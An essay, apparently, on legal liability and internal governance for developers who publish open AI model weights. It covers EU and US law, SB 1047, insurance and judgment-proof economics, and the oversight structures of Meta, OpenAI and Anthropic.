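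No American court seems to have held a developer liable for an attack or fraud that someone else committed with its published weights. Families who blame chatbots for their children's deaths have sued companies such as Character.AI and OpenAI, which ran the chatbots themselves. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that turn photographs of women into fake nudes.

The closest case concerns copyright. Artists sued Stability AI in 2023, and in August 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss their claim that the company had induced other people's infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion. The judge did not decide whether the company was liable, but the ruling shows that a developer can face a serious lawsuit over what others do with its weights. However, the claim relied on the artists' allegation that the model contained their work in some form, and a hospital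 could not make an equivalent argument.

Developers usually deny all responsibility in their open-weight licences. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Meta used for Muse Glimmer, provides the files "as is" and disclaims liability for damage. A company that downloads the model accepts those terms, but the hospital never agreed to them, so they don't prevent it from suing. Meta's Llama licences also required downloaders to cover Meta's costs if a third party sued over their use of the model, but a criminal is unlikely to do so.

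### Europe's new rules on defective products

European law is about to become more favourable to victims. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful. Its recitals, reproduced by the legislation monitor Lexaris, count software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

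Under the EU's revised product liability directive, a victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). The directive removes the old limits on what a manufacturer might have to pay. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* explains that courts can presume some of the necessary facts in the victim's favour, unless the manufacturer disproves them. A manufacturer can't use a contract, including a licence disclaimer, to avoid its liability to the victim.

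However, the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission wanted to avoid hampering innovation or research, according to its proposal in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022). A volunteer group that publishes a model for free would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a company would qualify if it publishes a free model to sell something else. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, but people can download weights without providing money or data.

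Meta would have a weak claim to the exclusion for Muse Spark Open, since it sells access to models from the same family and requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. The model may not even be open-source software. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Unbundling AI Openness* that a model can have open weights but closed training data, so a simple division between open and closed doesn't work. Courts will have to decide how much a developer must share to qualify.

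Even without the exclusion, the directive leaves out much of the harm that open weights might cause. It covers injuries to people, damage to their property and the loss of their private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that it doesn't cover lost money, so a pensioner defrauded with a model's help would get nothing under it. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital would get nothing either.

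It is also doubtful that a model is "defective" because it follows a criminal's instructions. Eversheds Sutherland notes that the law treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market as its manufacturer. A developer could therefore argue that whoever removed the safeguards and republished the model should pay, and that person may be an anonymous Hugging Face user with no money.

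The 1985 rules still apply to products that were on the market before the deadline. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open will stay in circulation for years, but unless a later update brings a model under the new rules, its victims will probably have to rely on the old ones, which were written when software was much less common.

Claims for carelessness depend on each country's law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive the idea. A Green member who favours liability said that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

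### Meta's objections to SB 1047

California nearly enacted a law making developers' responsibility for catastrophes explicit. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on essential services.

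The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules and caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, on top of any damages. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would have become responsible for the new version. The original developer would have remained responsible for cheaper modifications, such as removing the model's safeguards, which costs far less than $10 million.

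That June, Meta told Wiener that developers couldn't publish weights if they might be liable for what other people did with them. It also said the bill relied on safety standards that didn't yet exist, would hurt small companies that used open models, and would make AI less safe. Anthropic, which publishes no weights, asked for changes and later said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because it covered only large, expensive models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous.

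Meta's objection is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's post. If developers already faced significant liability for harm, a duty to take reasonable care should have changed little for them. Meta could fairly reply that the bill also required audits and allowed penalties before any harm happened. But its complaint about other people's use of its models suggests it didn't think existing law made it pay for the resulting harm.

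California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but doesn't give victims of a misused model a new right to compensation.

### Harm too large to pay for

Even a court that always identified the right developer couldn't make it pay more than its assets are worth. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in his 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company that would go bankrupt in a $1 billion disaster loses no more in a $100 billion one, so it ignores the other $99 billion when deciding how careful to be.

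Let x be what a developer spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of a disaster given that spending, H the harm and A the developer's assets. Society does best when the developer minimises:

x + p(x)H

But if the harm is greater than its assets, a selfish developer minimises:

x + p(x)A

Suppose a release could cause $100 billion of harm, and $50 million of extra testing and safeguards would cut the chance of that harm from 0.3% to 0.1%. The precautions would save society $200 million on average, so they are well worth buying. Whether the developer buys them depends on how much it would lose itself if the harm occurred.

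| Developer's assets | What the precautions save it on average | Does it pay $50 million for them? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 million | No |
| $10 billion | $20 million | No |
| $50 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| $100 billion or more | $200 million | Yes |

The problem affects whether a developer releases the weights as well as how much care it takes. Without the precautions, the developer with $1 billion expects to lose $3 million from publishing the weights, so it would publish them for a profit of $10 million even though the expected harm is $300 million.

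Start-ups are most likely to be in this position, and some of them publish very strong open models. But no company could pay for the worst cases. Ingham reports that Amodei has warned that AI could be capable of causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. A pandemic that killed 30 million people would cost $30 trillion even at $1 million per life. That is six times Nvidia's value, which Ingham puts at $5 trillion, and victims could not collect a company's full value after its shares had collapsed.

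### Customers protect themselves

Zuckerberg's point that people won't want misaligned agents applies only to harm to an agent's own user. If a fraudster uses an agent to trick a pensioner out of his savings, the agent has done what its user asked, and the pensioner is not a customer who can cancel a subscription.

Car buyers show a similar pattern. In a 2004 paper on the American "arms race" towards larger vehicles, the economist Michelle White estimated that for every fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes happened to others. Americans kept buying large vehicles: they were willing to pay for their own safety, but had little reason to pay for the safety of people in smaller cars.

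Safeguards that protect third parties can drive customers away. Hugging Face, for example, turned to an open model because safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help investigating an attack. People who download a model for free also can't put pressure on its developer by withholding payment.

Some business customers have reason to care whether a model harms other people. ActuIA notes that under the new European directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay if a defect in the agent injures someone. Such a company will want a safe model in its product, and that demand could reward a developer for making its official model more reliable. But the demand would do nothing about a copy that a criminal had modified and never meant to sell.

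### Would fear for their own lives restrain executives?

An executive and her family would be in danger like everyone else if her company's model started a pandemic. She therefore has a personal reason to avoid a catastrophe, even if no court could punish her afterwards.

But she is only one of the 8 billion people in danger. Suppose she thinks a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. If she values her own life at $10 million, her expected loss is $100. Even at $1 billion, it is only $10,000, and she could easily gain more than that from a successful release. At $10 million per life, the expected loss to everyone alive is $800 billion. She may care about those people too, but then she is being cautious out of conscience rather than self-interest.

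Someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible has even less reason to hold back. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that Huang has urged governments not to restrict AI over scenarios that haven't materialised. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that most chief executives its writer speaks to can't imagine superintelligence causing significant job losses, let alone anything worse. If they are wrong, fear of a catastrophe won't make them cautious, because they don't expect one.

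Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't necessarily stop people from building it either. Ingham reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, his stated reason was that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Many of those people keep working, often because they think someone less careful would build the same thing.

Fear can also be a reason for a developer to release its weights. Zuckerberg, who fears gatekeepers more than wide access, called it "quite dangerous" for competitors to hold back advanced models, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Someone who believes that will feel safer after publishing a strong model.

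### Making developers pay for more of the harm

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed several ways to strengthen liability in a 2024 paper on catastrophic risk from AI. One is strict liability, which would make developers pay for certain harms even if they had been careful, as American law already does for companies that use explosives. In a negligence case, a court mostly considers whether the developer skipped a reasonable precaution. A developer that ran all the usual tests might owe nothing, even if its mistake was to publish the model at all. Strict liability would make the developer account for the expected harm before deciding whether to publish.

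That still wouldn't solve Shavell's problem, because a bankrupt company can't pay under either rule. Weil therefore also proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose 50 such near misses happen for every catastrophe that costs $100 billion more than a developer could pay. If courts added $2 billion to the damages for each one, the developer would on average pay the missing $100 billion before the catastrophe happened.

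American courts might not allow such a large punitive award. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss had caused $10 million of damage, $2 billion would be 200 times that. The method also requires someone to notice near misses and trace them to the model, which is especially difficult with open weights. A catastrophe might also happen without any near misses before it.

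Weil's other main proposal is compulsory insurance. In the earlier example, an insurer that covered the whole $100 billion would charge at least $300 million for the release without precautions and $100 million with them. Even the smallest developer would then gain by spending $50 million on precautions to cut its premium by $200 million. The insurer would also be an outside judge with a reason to look for dangers, since it would have to pay for any harm that resulted from one it missed.

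But insurance makes a developer more careful only if the insurer can tell how careful it is. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the developer can be careless at the insurer's expense. AI insurers would have little past data to work with, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A car insurer can force a reckless driver off the road by refusing to renew his policy, but refusing to renew a developer's policy wouldn't take its published weights out of circulation. The developer would therefore have to buy cover for the whole life of the weights before publishing them.

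The insurance might also have to be partly public. American nuclear operators each buy about $500 million of private insurance per site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to roughly $16 billion in total. The law caps their liability at that amount, so victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining cost of a worse accident.

Defenders of open weights object that rules like these would prevent many beneficial releases, because the developer would pay for the harm but still receive little of the benefit. A $20 million premium might stop a non-profit from publishing a model worth $500 million to its users. Large companies could afford insurance more easily, and some would be glad to have fewer free competitors.

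I think this objection is convincing for most models but not for the most dangerous ones. A small translation model should be cheap to insure, or exempt, and a government that wants more free models can subsidise them. If an insurer demands billions to cover a model because it might help someone start a pandemic, the price is a reason to reconsider the release. But somebody has to decide which models are dangerous enough to need insurance. If the law relies on developers' own tests, a developer could avoid the premium by reporting a reassuring result.

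## Can boards and internal rules correct the conflict?

A company can restrain itself by giving someone other than its chief executive a say over releases. Mark Zuckerberg promised to do this in the essay Meta published in August 2026. He wrote that nobody, himself included, should be the "sole decision-maker" on deploying superintelligence. Meta's independent directors would therefore approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. He encouraged other developers to adopt similar arrangements and thought an industry-wide version would also help.

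### What Meta's directors can do

Directors who must approve the release criteria can reject weak ones, but directors who review a release can't necessarily stop it. Zuckerberg didn't say that Meta's directors could stop a release, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* reported the plan in much the same words. He also didn't say whether they would review a release before the weights were published, and a later review would be too late to prevent publication.

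Zuckerberg wrote that Meta "is implementing" the new structure, so its starting date is unclear. The first large open release after his essay was Muse Spark Open, nine weeks later. Meta didn't mention the directors in its announcement of that model or in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), published three days earlier. The directors may still have reviewed these models.

Meta's shareholders elect the whole board every year, and Zuckerberg has most of the votes. A director who blocked a release Zuckerberg wanted could lose their seat within months.

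In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, fined Meta $5 billion for breaking its privacy promises and made it set up a privacy committee of independent directors. A separate independent committee nominates the members, and removing one takes a supermajority vote. Zuckerberg announced no such protections for the directors who will review AI models.

Stock exchange rules count directors as independent if they don't work for the company and have no close business ties to it, but independent directors can still have strong opinions. Marc Andreessen, a venture investor who joined Meta's board in 2008, wrote in 2023 that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths. His firm also invests in AI companies, including Mistral.

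Even well-protected, open-minded directors might not correct the conflict, because American company law generally requires them to be loyal to the company and its shareholders. They ought to object if Zuckerberg's belief in openness led him to publish a model at a loss to Meta. But directors who thought only of shareholders would have approved the harmful release in the earlier example, where the developer gained $155 million while society as a whole lost $200 million. The law lets directors refuse such a release, for instance to protect the company's long-term reputation, but it doesn't oblige them to put the public first.

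### Who decides under Meta's frameworks

In its first safety framework, Meta (2025) left release decisions to an unnamed "leadership team". Reviewers from several departments assessed the risk that remained after safeguards, and the leadership team could then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta conceded that nobody could yet measure precisely how much a model would help an attacker, so senior managers also made the final judgment about that.

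Meta updated its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, when it launched the first Muse Spark. Under the framework, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model a risk level before Meta adds safeguards. One passage allows either official to approve the release, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

This made it easier to tell who was responsible. But Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also ran the division that built the models, and the Director of Alignment and Risk worked under him. Employees who thought Meta had broken the framework could report it confidentially, but their reports would go to those two officials and an internal governance team.

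| Meta's framework | Who approves a release | What the directors do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A "leadership team" | No role in the steps leading to a release |
| April 2026 | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Oversee product and regulatory compliance in general |
| Superintelligence Scaling Framework, in use by October 2026 | Not named in the October announcements | Under Zuckerberg's August plan, approve the criteria and review each release |

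The April framework also committed Meta to publishing a report on each major release that would describe the internal process that recommended it. Meta promised to update a report promptly if a closed model became open, as Muse Spark 1.2 did in October. If the new framework retains those commitments, the full report on Muse Spark Open should show whether the directors reviewed it.

The criteria directors approve could matter more than how carefully they review each model. Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Wonder without safeguards had reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower.

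The lower rating is reasonable for Wonder as long as Meta keeps the weights and runs the safeguards itself. It wouldn't be reasonable for published weights, because downloaders can remove the safeguards. If the directors had approved "moderate risk after safeguards" as the criterion for both closed and open releases, they could check every model conscientiously and still release a dangerous one.

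### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to oversee himself. He left the committee in September, when OpenAI made it independent of management and chose Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to lead it. OpenAI said the committee would receive briefings on the safety tests of major models and could delay a release.

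The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had set conditions for not opposing the change. The committee now belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the business's directors. The committee can halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own thresholds. Kolter can attend the business's board meetings but can't be a board member.

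The attorneys general also required the business's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. This requirement addresses the weakness of ordinary directors more directly than anything Zuckerberg has announced, but it doesn't remove every financial interest. The Foundation received about 26% of the business, so at that share, each $100 billion rise in OpenAI's value would make it about $26 billion richer on paper. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the business's board.

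It is hard to tell whether the committee has ever used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had halted a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been an obvious model for the committee to stop, but OpenAI's explanation, that the model hadn't quite met the bar, fits a decision by management just as well.

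An earlier OpenAI board had the formal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make its decision last. It dismissed him in November 2023, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares they owned, threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

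One of the three, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. The dispute wasn't about publishing weights, but directors can't review a release they hear about afterwards. They also can't easily overrule a chief executive if the staff and the main investor will leave with him.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They elect some of Anthropic's directors, who by July 2026 made up a majority of the board, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026).

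The Trust influences releases mostly by choosing directors. Its most direct power is its say over risk reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, but that power comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which the company can amend. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. An earlier version of the policy required the board to consult the Trust before making changes, so the trustees presumably had a chance to object, but if they did, they didn't prevent the change.

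Yoshino and Lemos call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but say it works in near-total secrecy. They criticize its unpublished governing agreement, its one-year terms for trustees, and shareholders' poorly understood powers to override it. They wrote before Anthropic listed its shares in November. Companies normally have to publish their main governing documents when they list, so the agreement's terms may now be clearer. The listing also brought in many new shareholders who would lose money if the Trust held back a profitable model.

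| | Meta's independent directors | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg casting most of the votes | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The existing trustees |
| Power over a release | Approve criteria and review each model, with no announced veto | Can halt it | Elects most directors and must approve some risk reports |
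| Information | Not described in Zuckerberg's plan | Briefings on safety tests, and the chair's access to board meetings | Risk reports |
| Known cases of blocking a release | None | None, and the chair won't say | None |

The last row of the table is weak evidence against these bodies, because managers may drop a plan if they expect an objection. But all three arrangements are designed mainly to stop dangerous releases. A developer can also withhold a model that would do a lot of good, and an overseer that can only veto releases can't correct that.

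### Three conditions from Meta's Oversight Board

Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to rule on disputed posts on its social networks. Meta must obey the board's orders to restore or remove a post, and the board has issued more than 200 such decisions. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, which Meta can reject. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of them at least partly.

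From this experience, Yoshino and Lemos propose three conditions for overseeing AI companies. The overseers must be independent and come from different parts of the world. They need standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, and they must publish their decisions along with the company's response.

Independence, as they define it, requires overseers who can bind the company, control their own membership and rely on money that the company can't withdraw. Overseers should also serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. Meta's directors don't control their own membership and may not be able to bind the company. OpenAI's committee can bind the company, but the Foundation's board chooses its members. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, but shareholders may be able to overrule them. All three bodies are also mostly American, although published weights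 reach every country.

None of the three companies has permanent standards. In 2025 Meta based its risk levels on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and in April 2026 it changed the test to whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. The new test is stricter, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack even if a competitor's model would have helped just as much. But Meta could have loosened the test as easily as it tightened it, and six months later it was using a framework with a different name. Requiring the directors to approve such changes would at least prevent managers from making them on their own. OpenAI's clause about competitors and Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause show that their standards can change too.

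Some changes to release criteria are necessary, since tests written for one generation of models can be useless for the next. A company could still agree not to change the criteria for a model once testing has begun.

Publishing decisions is the easiest condition to meet, but none of these bodies does it for individual releases. Meta's reports give management's reasons, but not what the directors asked or whether anyone disagreed. Overseers could publish their decisions without details that would help someone build a weapon. Meta already reserves the right to remove sensitive information from its reports and promises to explain why as far as it safely can.

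The Oversight Board is only a partial model for decisions about weights. It usually rules after Meta has acted, which can work for posts because Meta can restore one it wrongly removed, but released weights can't be recalled. A case can also take months, a long delay in such a fast market. And the board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but not on the rules behind them. When Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, the board could only complain that April that the company had acted hastily.

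### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on how they would police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, NDTV Profit reported, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord contained little that was new for OpenAI, which already had a board committee, or for Meta, whose chief executive had promised a directors' review seven weeks earlier. An external auditor could add more, but only if the developer did not choose or pay the auditor. In Gujarat, external auditors' reports on factories became much more truthful after the factories stopped choosing and paying the auditors. For open weights, the audit would also have to finish before the release.

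Two days after the accord, the Oversight Board wrote an open letter to AI developers. Its title, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), sums up the Board's position.

Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Its first meeting produced no new rules, so the accord still depended on the companies keeping their word, though a report the force has commissioned could change this.

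### Outsiders have interests too

Supporters of developers' freedom can object that no outsider is neutral. Governments, for example, want their own country to lead. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that American officials pressed Meta in June 2026 to submit its models for voluntary federal review. Meta was then the only large American developer that hadn't agreed to this, according to unnamed sources in a New York Times report summarised by the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ in *ABD'den Meta'ya yapay zeka baskısı iddiası*. Yeniçağ adds that Trump's executive order earlier that month aimed to preserve America's lead in AI, remove red tape and strengthen national security.

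A government with those aims has a reason to approve American models quickly. Zuckerberg appealed to that motive in his August essay, warning that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He also proposed giving the government unfinished versions of new models, and perhaps letting it use advanced systems before others do. Officials with sole access to a powerful hacking tool might then want to postpone its release for reasons other than public safety.

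Competitors also have interests in the decision. Under an industry-wide version of Meta's review, staff from Anthropic or OpenAI could be judging a free rival to their own products, and Nvidia's staff could be judging a model that would help sell chips.

Auditors hired by the developer have a reason to be lenient, because they want their next contract. A non-profit tester whose donors fear AI may lean towards caution. Yoshino and Lemos also have a possible bias, since they recommend an institution much like the one they belong to.

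In September, Zuckerberg said that independent experts and critics were already reviewing the work of Meta's AI division, and that a wide and varied network of outside advisers and evaluators would help the industry earn trust, ETV Bharat reported. People with different interests could expose one another's biases, as the two sides in a lawsuit do. But Meta would still make the final decision if it chose the advisers and could ignore them.

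### Comparing the people who could decide

Even if every possible decision-maker has interests, that isn't a reason to let the developer decide alone. A judge with political opinions is still a better choice to settle a lawsuit than one of the parties. The choice should depend on how often each decision-maker would be wrong, in which direction, and how much damage the mistakes would do.

Suppose developers want to publish 200 models, of which 100 would do more harm than good and 100 the reverse. The figures below are invented and assume that an outside reviewer spots more harmful releases than developers do but also blocks more good ones, and that the reviewer and developers make their mistakes independently.

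| Who must approve the release | Harmful models published | Beneficial models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 40 | 5 |
| The outside reviewer alone | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 8 | 24 |

If blocking a beneficial model is as bad as publishing a harmful one, requiring approval from both the developer and the reviewer works best, with 32 mistakes compared with 40 for the reviewer alone and 45 for the developer alone. Letting the developer decide alone works best only if blocking a beneficial model is at least 1.7 times as bad as publishing a harmful one. That could be true of a small translation model but is unlikely for a model that might help start a pandemic, especially since a developer can publish a blocked model later.

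A biased reviewer can still be useful. Suppose a government wanted national leadership so much that it wrongly approved 50 of the 100 harmful models, compared with the developer's 40. If both had to approve each release and their errors were independent, only about 20 would be released.

These results hold only if the developer and the reviewer make different mistakes. If the reviewer sees only the developer's tests, the same flawed test can mislead both. In the first example, as many as 20 harmful models could then be published instead of eight. Shared interests have a similar effect. A government that wants the world to build on American models has much the same reason to favour an open release as Meta does, so its approval is less reassuring than approval from an insurer that would have to pay for the damage.
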